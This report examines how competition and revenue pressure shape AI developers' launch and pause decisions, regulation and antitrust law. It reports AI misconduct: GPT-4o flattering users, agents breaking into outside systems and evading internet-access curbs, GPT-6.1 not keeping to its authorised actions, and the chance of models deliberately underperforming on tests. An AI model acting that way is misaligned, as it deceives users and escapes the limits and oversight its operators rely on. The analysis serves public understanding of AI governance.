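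None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether a model could launch measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the standard tests and a trial with a small number of users had gone well. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a launch, even when users in a trial seemed to like the model.

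OpenAI did not mention rivals or revenue as a cause, and the episode doesn't prove that either hurried the launch. But it does show that pressure to make money could influence a launch decision through the way a company measures success. A company that wants people to keep using its product has good reason to track what they like, and in this case OpenAI gave that measure more weight than a warning from people whose job was to notice problems. El and Zou's experiment similarly trained models on an audience's choices, but that audience was simulated, while OpenAI trained a real product on real ratings.

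The developer corrected the fault quickly because it was easy to see, and users posted absurd examples within days. A fault that pleased users but was less obviously absurd could have lasted much longer.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

At Harvard in May 2024, Altman called advertising a "last resort" for OpenAI's business and said he found the combination of ads and AI uniquely unsettling. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in the United States, and in February it began the tests with ChatGPT users on the free plan and the cheapest subscription.

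The financial motive is clearer here than in the other two cases. OpenAI lost about $21 billion in 2025, and most ChatGPT users don't pay. OpenAI presented ads as a way to give more people access with fewer usage limits, which also reflects its need for money.

Altman had expressed reluctance about ads but had not committed to avoiding them, so OpenAI broke no rule. It also adopted new rules along with the ads, promising that advertisers would not influence ChatGPT's answers or see people's conversations, and that it would not show ads near sensitive subjects such as health and politics. It also said it did not try to maximise the time people spend in ChatGPT.

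Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI when the tests began, wrote in the New York Times that the first ads would probably follow these principles. She worried that later versions would not, because the company was building a business that gave it strong incentives to override its own rules. Her forecast would be easier to test if OpenAI published measurements of how ads affect answers and use.

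Competition also gave Anthropic a commercial reason to adopt a stricter rule after a rival made an unpopular decision. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it would keep Claude free of ads, and it ran Super Bowl commercials mocking the idea of ads in a chatbot. The promise cost Anthropic less than it would have cost OpenAI, because Anthropic earns a much larger share of its revenue from businesses.

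### Claude models that Anthropic held back

Time magazine reported in 2026 that Anthropic had held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet for a few days in February 2025 while staff worked out whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's policy at the time required stronger protections for a model that could give serious help with this. The company concluded that the model was safe enough and released it on 24 February.

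Even a few days had some commercial value that month, because xAI had released Grok 3 the week before and OpenAI released GPT-4.5 three days after. But a few days is little to give up to resolve a doubt about biological weapons, and this case doesn't show what Anthropic would do if the answer took three months.

A longer delay came a year later. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, quotes Amodei as writing in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, the four-month delay was about as long as a whole lead. In November, Amodei claimed more broadly that Anthropic had given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points" for its mission.

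Nobody outside the company can calculate what the Mythos delay cost, because that depends on how many customers would have bought the model and how rivals would have responded. The claim is still more informative than a general statement of values because it includes dates and an admitted loss.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that such cases form a pattern. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) credited the company with some good decisions at substantial cost and called others deeply disappointing. He later added that circumstances sometimes force Anthropic's decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see. For example, a company that delays a model because it lacks the computing power to serve it could truthfully describe the extra safety work it did in the meantime.

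### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems or got around restrictions on their internet access.

OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the part of its reinforcement learning that prepares models for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. It began rolling out GPT-6 Astra six days later, so the pause either delayed the launch only slightly or fitted into a schedule with some slack.

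A second pause in September was broader. OpenAI said it would stop other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them that involved tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company gave no end date, saying it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* adds that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns.

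Of all OpenAI's decisions, shelving GPT-6.1 is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that revenue always comes first. The company was making heavy losses, and a new model usually brings in new sales. Its revenue stalled that autumn, and both the shelving and the weak reception of GPT-6.2 may have contributed.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Businesses won't want to give an agent access to their files if it exceeds its instructions, and after the attack on Hugging Face, another such incident could have driven customers away and led to legal claims. Choi and his co-authors expect companies to restrain themselves under these conditions, when harm is likely and much of it would fall on the company that launches the model. OpenAI's decision is therefore no reason to expect the same restraint about a danger that customers couldn't see.

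OpenAI may also have had more time than it seemed to a few months earlier. It planned to delay its own IPO until 2027 to see how investors received Anthropic's, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A company that isn't about to sell shares has less need for an impressive launch that quarter, though it still has to pay for its computing power.

### What Anthropic told investors about pauses

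Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, less than four weeks before it went public. Descriptions of risks fill 93 of its 335 pages, according to CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The risks range from "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" to damage to Amodei's reputation (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*).

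Anthropic warned investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). In a passage quoted by Yeni Şafak, it added that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that accept no such limits. It also acknowledged that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them properly.

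A prospectus is in some ways better evidence than a blog post, because a company can face legal claims if its prospectus misleads investors. But that liability also gives the company a reason to list everything that could go wrong. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies initial public offerings, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. Anthropic also commits itself to very little by using the word "could". Its warnings show that management sees a trade-off between safety and growth, but not how large it is or which usually takes priority.

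The prospectus may play down Anthropic's willingness to accept such costs. Thezvi read it as an attempt to sound as much like a normal company as possible. If he is right, Anthropic gave investors a less demanding account of its safety plans than it gives the public, and either account could be the less accurate one.

Warning investors that Anthropic might pause training could make later restraint legally easier, because those who bought shares after reading the warnings will find it harder to complain when it does pause. The founders also hold 50.1% of the votes, so unhappy shareholders can't simply replace them. Neither protection helps if Anthropic needs to raise a large amount of new money from investors who have lost patience.

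### Delaying the next model to January

In the same prospectus, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month to better protect its model weights from theft. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data.

On 30 November, eleven days after the flotation, Amodei publicly announced the delay in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Pretraining would start in January instead of November, at least six weeks late, and Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. He said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to the Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed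 limit’ on AI* reported that Anthropic had also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

Amodei called the delays "costly", according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged about $7.8 billion per six weeks, which is a rough upper limit on the cost of the six-week delay. The actual cost will be much lower, because customers go on paying for existing models. Anthropic loses the extra business that the next model would have brought in during its first six weeks, plus any customers who leave for a rival and don't return. It may recover some of the loss by using the spare computing power to serve customers.

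The blog Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic can check that a delay took place, because only the company knew the original date and only it will know when pretraining starts. Products that bring in money now also arrived without any visible delay. Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September, and new versions of Fable and Mythos followed on 9 November, ten days before the flotation.

This criticism is partly right. The delay affects a model that customers had never been promised, and outsiders would more readily believe a delay to an announced launch. But the blog also concedes that Anthropic would have taken a legal risk by inventing a delay in its prospectus. Anthropic also decided on the delay and disclosed it before selling any shares to the public, when it had strong reason to reassure investors about growth. That makes the delay harder to dismiss as publicity for an essay.

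Outsiders can judge some of the results. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic moved technical staff to security, monitoring and alignment work, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number means little unless we know how many of the issues were serious and how many Anthropic would have fixed anyway.

Six weeks is a real concession when a company's lead is only a few months, but it is tiny compared with the time some researchers think safety needs. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, called the essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. In his view, no company could delay that long alone, however sincere it was.

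### The 14-day wait

Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help make future models more capable. Safety, security and alignment research are exempt.

The commercial stake here is probably larger than for the pretraining delay. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the speedup to help from AI. Thezvi takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

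A 14-day wait hardly threatens that plan. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a new model lets researchers work 20% faster than the previous one did. They can still use the previous model during the wait, so they lose only about 2.8 days of work at their old speed. In the same essay, Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. On the same assumption, they would lose 12 to 18 days of work.

The gap between 14 days and 60 could reflect a collective-action problem, with Anthropic accepting a short wait alone but wanting everyone to accept a longer one together. It could also reflect a company's caution in testing an unfamiliar rule, and Amodei did call the wait an experiment that Anthropic might lengthen. The second explanation will become more plausible if Anthropic moves closer to 60 days while its rivals adopt nothing similar.

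The company itself decides which research counts as safety work, so outsiders would need to see inside the company to know whether it keeps this rule. The evaluators it has admitted could check, but thezvi reports that developers have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Competition can therefore make a safety rule harder to check even if the rule stays in place.

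### Why a 15.9% rise in one day proves little

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. If investors were rewarding caution, the rise would contradict the idea that financial markets push developers to hurry. But the price had moved almost as much on other days for reasons unrelated to a delay.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 November | $83 offer price, $111.50 at the opening, $97.17 at the close | First day of trading |
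| 25 November | $73.85 at the lowest point | AI shares had been falling |
| 27 November | $91.88 at the close | Last close before the announcement |
| 30 November | $98.85 in early trading, $106.45 at the close | Amodei's essay, and entry into the MSCI indexes |
| 3 December | $121.04 at the close | Nasdaq announced that Anthropic would join the Nasdaq 100 |

The prices come from WPXI, The Straits Times, Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* and a German market report, *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026). The 27 November price is the 30 November close minus that day's rise of $14.57.

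The share price rose 24% between its low on 25 November and the close on 27 November, without any news of a delay. On its first day of trading, the share fell 13% from open to close. A 15.9% rise in a share this volatile is not unusual enough to need a special explanation.

A competing explanation is that index funds may have driven the rise. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, added Anthropic to its main global ones at the close of trading on 30 November. Funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares, and they often buy near the close. Slightly more than half of the day's rise came after early trading, which is consistent with this explanation. But MSCI had announced the change in advance, so other investors could already have bought the shares. Joining an index also doesn't guarantee a rise. The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026) reports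 that SpaceX's shares fell nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq 100.

Investors who had read the prospectus had known about the delay for five weeks, and a share price should respond mainly to what investors didn't already expect. The 14-day wait, the paused releases and the essay's proposed laws were new, and those laws could hurt some of Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic. Even if the essay caused the whole rise, the price alone couldn't show which part of the essay investors liked.

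Tech Trenches mentions the index problem but still concludes that the market "did not read six weeks as a cost". That also goes too far, because the shares might have risen by 20% without the delay. To isolate the delay's effect, a researcher would need to compare Anthropic with similar companies on the same day, but no other frontier developer like it was listed on its own. Repeating the comparison over many delays would help, but there has been only one delay since the flotation.

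Anthropic's share price over several years would matter more for its safety rules than the price on any one day. Its founders can ignore a one-day drop, but a long decline would be harder to ignore because the company pays employees partly in shares and will probably need to raise more capital.

### What insiders say about the pressure

Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, told the Wall Street Journal that the company's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept moving ahead, according to The State of AI, a website about the industry. He had joined earlier that year because of the company's reputation for safety. NDTV reported that he left before his shares vested, so he apparently gave up money to speak.

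His account deserves some weight for that reason, and also because it doesn't favor either side. Someone trying to discredit Anthropic would not have called its safety work sincere. But he described a general pressure without identifying a test that the company skipped, and he had worked there for less than a year. His account is better evidence that developers feel pressure from competition than that this pressure changes what they do.

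Other insiders spoke out in the same week. Evan Hubinger, a senior scientist at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to Hindustan Times. Drake Thomas, who works on safety there, said he would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of survival. These statements suggest that at least some employees would support a delay that reduced the value of their shares, but they are about the size of the danger and do not show whether commercial pressure changed a decision.

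Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now campaigns on AI safety, said that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI were "moving fast and breaking things" in pursuit of market share. He left OpenAI in 2024, so he is a better witness to its earlier culture than to decisions made in 2026.

The companies do not entirely reject these accounts. Four days after Coxon announced his departure, Amodei (2026) accepted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom and make the risks of AI more acute, but maintained that Anthropic had tried to put "caution over speed and prudence over profit". In its reply to the Financial Times, OpenAI defended the balance it had struck without claiming that speed didn't matter. The remaining dispute is about how well each company resists the pressure, which outsiders are least able to observe.

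### What 272 experts expect from competition

A survey can at least reach people who had no reason to leave or to speak to a journalist. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. It used three rounds of the Delphi method in late 2025, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers.

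One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics". The researchers defined it as AI developers or states racing to develop and deploy AI for strategic or economic advantage, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. Experts judged how severe the harm would be between 2025 and 2030 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). They gave one rating assuming that companies and governments added no new safeguards, and another assuming that they made practical, cost-effective efforts.

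| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe with no new safeguards | Chance with practical efforts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

Competitive dynamics therefore tied for the highest severity. Its fall from 16.6% to 7% is proportionally larger than the falls for the other three risks. Competitive dynamics started lowest of the four, so the difference can't be explained by Saeri and colleagues' point that risks with a high starting figure have more room to fall. The experts may consider a race easier to restrain than the capabilities it produces. They may also have imagined different policies, because the researchers deliberately didn't say what practical efforts would involve.

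In this study, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or a comparable harm to something like democracy. The financial threshold is low for this industry, where Anthropic's market value changed by well over $100 billion on 30 November alone. Because a catastrophe need not involve any deaths, the 16.6% figure is not the chance that racing will cause mass deaths by 2030.

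The experts agreed less than the averages suggest. The 95% confidence interval for the 16.6% average runs from 12.0% to 21.6%, but this measures uncertainty about the average, and individual answers can vary much more widely. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices, and only 26.8% chose the most common one, weapons and cyberattacks.

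The contrast may be partly due to who answered each question. Experts rated severity only for risks within their own expertise, whereas everyone chose from the full list of concerns. People who specialise in AI races may understand them better than other experts, or they may have chosen the subject because it already worried them. Han, who built several of the race models, is one of the study's many co-authors, and many of those co-authors also served as experts. The ratings are therefore not fully independent of the theory. They summarise what informed people believed before the incidents of 2026, and they can't show that competition changed any particular launch.

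### Which decisions become public

Almost everything known about these decisions comes from someone who chose to reveal it. Employees and testers usually go to journalists when they think something has gone wrong, so leaks mostly describe haste. Official posts tend to emphasize restraint, because companies write about their own delays to look responsible. GPT-4o is a partial exception, since OpenAI described its own failure in detail, but only after millions of people could see it.

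Nobody has much reason to describe a launch in which the company finished its tests on schedule, or a rushed launch that caused no visible trouble and upset no one enough to talk.

Uneven disclosure can greatly distort the public record of launch decisions. Suppose developers make 100 such decisions, of which they rush 10, delay 5 for safety and handle the other 85 normally. If leaks reveal four of the rushed launches and company posts reveal four of the delays, the public sees equal numbers of each, even though developers rushed twice as often as they delayed and usually did neither. An observer might wrongly conclude that developers are as often cautious as hasty. Different rates of leaking could just as easily make developers look worse than they are.

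For this reason, counting cases can't establish whether haste or restraint is more common. The cases are better evidence of what is possible. Anthropic's prospectus and OpenAI's shelved model show that a developer under heavy financial pressure can still delay, and the GPT-4o update shows that a developer can give a popular measure of success more weight than a tester's doubts.

A fair count would need a list of decisions that were not chosen for being interesting. Embedded evaluators could compile one if, before testing began, developers told them each model's planned launch date and which tests they planned to finish before launch. The evaluators could then record every change to the date or the tests, including changes that no one wanted to publicise.

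## Laws and agreements across a divided industry

When Anthropic postponed training its next model, none of its rivals had to wait. A law or joint agreement can bind several developers at once, but in December 2026 no single law or agreement bound all of them.

### Why one rule rarely reaches every developer

A government can most easily regulate companies that sell or operate in its own territory. The European Union's AI Act covers any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, but a developer can avoid the Act by not selling there. California can fine a company in San Francisco much more easily than one in Hangzhou.

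Size limits leave out other developers. California's SB 53, a publish-and-follow law, puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Amodei, who supported the bill, wrote that it applies only to the very largest AI companies. This spares start-ups the paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. Anthropic's revenue in 2024 was $390 million. Because the threshold is based on revenue in the previous calendar year, SB 53 would have exempted Anthropic from those duties throughout 2025, when it was already a leading developer.

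Many rules also apply only once a company releases a model. China's 2023 measures on generative AI, for example, don't cover models that a company doesn't offer to the public. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing at OpenAI, so a rule of this kind would not yet have covered them. SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models.

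Open-weight models are even harder to regulate. A law can make the developer test a model before publishing it, but the developer can't recall the copies afterwards, and anyone who has one can train the safeguards out. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat someone who alters a model as its new provider only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and removing safeguards takes far less.

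### The main rules compared

| Rule and status | Who it covers | What it requires | Who checks | What a breach costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act (duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026) | Developers that put such models on the EU market, with the strictest duties above a computing threshold | Testing, reducing serious risks, security and incident reports | The European Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
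| EU code of practice (published July 2025) | Developers that sign | A detailed way of meeting the Act's duties, including a safety framework | The AI Office | An easier way to prove compliance, while the Act still applies |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Publishing and following a framework, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | The state's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
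| New York's RAISE Act (takes effect on 1 January 2027) | Much the same developers | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours | A new state office and the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| China's generative AI measures (in force since August 2023) | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Control of content, and a security assessment for services that could sway public opinion | The national internet regulator and other agencies | Warnings, or an order to suspend the service |
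| White House accord (signed September 2026) | The companies that signed | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | The auditor | Reputation |

The penalties differ greatly. The largest fine for a single violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which Anthropic took in about every eight minutes at its third-quarter pace. A fine of three per cent of a year's revenue at that pace would be about $2 billion.

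Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the EU code in 2025. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act, and has to show in some other way that it does. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which deals with catastrophic risk. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

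Developers can sign the code without disclosing more to the public. The code requires developers of the riskiest models to give their safety frameworks to the AI Office, but they must publish a summary only if that would help to deal with the risk. Mistral signed, and a year later it still had not published the safety framework it had promised in Seoul.

The White House accord covers fewer companies, but two of them had scored poorly in the safety audits. According to press reports from September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump, and no court can enforce it. Amodei wrote that the accord advocates steps similar to Anthropic's acceptance of outside evaluators.

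The United States still had no federal law on frontier AI when Amodei published his second essay at the end of November. In 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against stopping states from making their own AI laws. Amodei now wants a federal law that sets minimum requirements and mostly leaves states free to go further, according to passages that thezvi quotes. He also says that complying with this law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm caused by carelessness.

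### How a developer can comply while doing less

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test a dangerous model for eight weeks before release, but a rival is about to launch and the company has time for only three. Releasing the model after three weeks would break SB 53 unless the company first changed the promise to three weeks. The company then has 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification, so the public may learn of the change after the launch.

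The law still makes it harder for a developer to hide that it has weakened its safety rules. The developer has to explain the change in writing and may not make materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, and employees who report a serious danger have legal protection. These provisions would help a regulator or a journalist show that competition had prompted a change, but would not give either of them the power to reverse it.

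A developer can also write one framework for the law and another for itself. Thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company may have a good reason for this, since lawyers will want the legally binding text to promise only what the company is certain to do. But the company can then drop an ambitious promise from its own policy without changing the one the state enforces.

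In February 2026, The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied this, saying that its framework's wording was ambiguous. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. If ambiguity is a good defence, a law that requires companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them rewards vague frameworks, because it is easier to show that a company has broken an exact promise.

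Stricter reporting rules may not solve this. Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments, and thezvi agrees but doubts anyone could specify a report that a determined company would find hard to game. Independent auditors could notice an evasive report, but to stop a launch they would need a standard the developer had not written and an authority willing to apply it.

### Proposals to bind rivals together

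During 2026, the heads of several developers proposed rules that would apply to their competitors as well as themselves.

| Proposal | What someone would measure | Who could refuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hassabis, July: an industry standards body | Results of tests before release | Any developer, unless a law backs the body |
| Musk, July: review by competitors | Security risks that rivals find in an unreleased model | Any developer |
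| Amodei, September: embedded evaluators | Whether a company keeps to its safety practices, seen from inside | Any developer, until governments require it |
| Amodei, September: coordination among democracies | Computing power, training runs and the use of AI to improve AI | Any developer, and the antitrust authorities |
| Amodei, November: legislation | Capability, and whether safeguards have kept up with it | Congress, and developers beyond the reach of US law |
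| Pachocki, November: common limits | How well a model predicts text, among other things | Any developer |

Business Standard reports that the body Hassabis proposed could eventually coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe. To do that, it would need far more authority than a laboratory that only runs tests, because otherwise a company that disliked its decision could leave. Musk's plan has a different weakness, because a company would have to give an unreleased model to the people most eager to copy it.

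In September, Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and called the evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. The law firm Holland & Knight's guide *AI Pacing Agreements* illustrates the second step with a checkpoint. If a model could exploit software flaws at a certain success rate, its developer would have to obtain particular safety certificates before continuing. Regulators would find such a checkpoint easier to enforce than a general duty to be careful, provided that developers could not train a model to do badly on the test.

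Amodei's November outline would legally require testing by government agencies or organisations they license, according to WPXI, and let the authorities block the training or deployment of a model that reached a capability threshold before its safeguards were ready. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people. Altman endorsed the September plan in a post on X. In late November he and Brockman made their own proposal for compulsory safeguards at each capability threshold, but neither they nor Amodei can make a competitor comply.

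### A speed limit based on prediction

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on a limit that depends on how well their models predict text. A language model works by giving a probability to each possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. His measure takes the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and averages its logarithm over a long test text of N tokens:

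log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

A lower score means better prediction. On OpenAI's main test data, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). At about 0.76, OpenAI's model began to solve open mathematical problems that the company had been setting. Pachocki expects further dramatic abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these scores are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% at 0.76, and would be about 50% in the range that worries him.

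Under his proposal, developers would promise not to cross a certain level until they could monitor AI behaviour better, for instance with a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. The proposal is attractive because nobody has to guess which dangerous ability will appear next.

But companies can't yet compare their scores. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 100 on the same passage. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, they score 1.0 and 0.8. A simple solution is to divide the total loss by the number of letters instead, which would give both models the same score.

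Other weaknesses are harder to fix. Pachocki accepts that letting a model reason at length makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a company could stay within the limit and still build a much more dangerous system. His figures also come from private OpenAI code, which rivals can't use to test their own models. A shared test text would solve that, but developers would have to keep it out of their training data, because models predict memorised text very well.

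Altman backed the idea, according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. Pachocki did not say which milestone would lift the limit or who would verify it, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI unit would all have to accept the same measurements. The Vanguard USA found no sign that another developer had agreed. OpenAI published its own figures first, though Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stands.

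### Which joint steps antitrust law allows

Developers that agreed to one of these limits without a law behind it might break the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute. Section 1 forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits to competition against harms. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering the companies' reasons, and these usually include agreements to restrict output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a joint pause looks very much like an agreement to restrict output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

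The risk depends on how the cooperation is designed. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities and notifies other developers, who stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The table lists versions of this scheme alongside milder forms of cooperation.

| Step | Legal position |
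| --- | --- |
| Sharing reports of attacks, incidents and technical flaws | Usually defensible, since the agencies accepted similar sharing in cybersecurity |
| Testing one another's models | Usually defensible, but less certain for unreleased models, which reveal a company's plans |
| Writing common technical standards | Usually judged by the rule of reason, and riskier if the standard shuts out competitors |
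| Each company pausing by its own decision | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Each company hiring the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | More defensible than a direct agreement, though one company's failed test still restrains the others |
| A formal agreement to pause together | Serious risk of being illegal per se |

Companies have already used some of the milder forms of cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may explain this limit. Protecting trade secrets is an equally plausible reason.

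An agreement among AI developers to pause might violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The association argued that price competition would endanger public safety. The court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which rests on the assumption that competition is good. A court might treat a catastrophic risk from AI differently, because most of the potential victims are not customers. But a company's lawyers have to consider what a lawsuit would cost even if the company eventually won. A private plaintiff who wins can recover three times its losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials decide not to.

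Measures that help companies keep up restraint can therefore also expose them to legal risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, companies can sustain a slowdown more easily if each sees quickly what the others are doing. Felstead points out that inspections, penalties for cheating and duties to notify competitors would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. Developers can avoid some of this risk if each admits evaluators separately and decides for itself how to respond to what the evaluators publish. Holland & Knight notes that embedding evaluators doesn't require competitors to coordinate.

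Even OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a careful rival and start helping it could raise antitrust problems. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the rival would have to accept its help, and Felstead thinks a court might then see the arrangement as an agreement to restrict output.

### What could protect a joint slowdown

Amodei wrote in September that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said OpenAI had been talking to Anthropic and Google about safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. Both can be right, since companies may discuss a software flaw without permission and still need government help before agreeing to delay their models. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants'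 Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broader exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

Officials were unenthusiastic. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law could accommodate cooperation on safety and offered any frontier developer a meeting, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, also thought that genuine safety work needed no exemption. Woodward mentioned a 2014 statement in which the agencies accepted the sharing of technical information about cyber threats. That statement is little help with a slowdown because it covers threat signatures and defences, not the timing of product releases.

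Companies have a few possible routes to more certainty:

- The agencies could issue new guidelines. They withdrew their old ones on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and opened a joint inquiry into the subject in February 2026.
- A group of developers could describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which says how the department would view it.
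- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which protects joint research from per se condemnation and triple damages but excludes agreements to restrict output.
- Congress could copy the antitrust exemption that it gave to cybersecurity information sharing in 2015.
- Congress could order every developer to stop at a stated danger level. Obeying a law is not a conspiracy, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear.

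Guidelines and letters are quicker but weaker. They show companies what federal agencies intend to do, and courts may find them persuasive, but they don't bind private plaintiffs or the states. An order from Congress is the strongest protection and would also cover companies that would never have joined an agreement, but Felstead thought it the least likely option in the near term.

Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption, though many would welcome guidance. One recalled a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another objected to letting antitrust agencies weigh safety against competition, because doing so is outside their expertise and could lead them to consider many other social aims. The Chamber represents business and chose the experts, so their views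 can't be taken as representative of antitrust lawyers generally.

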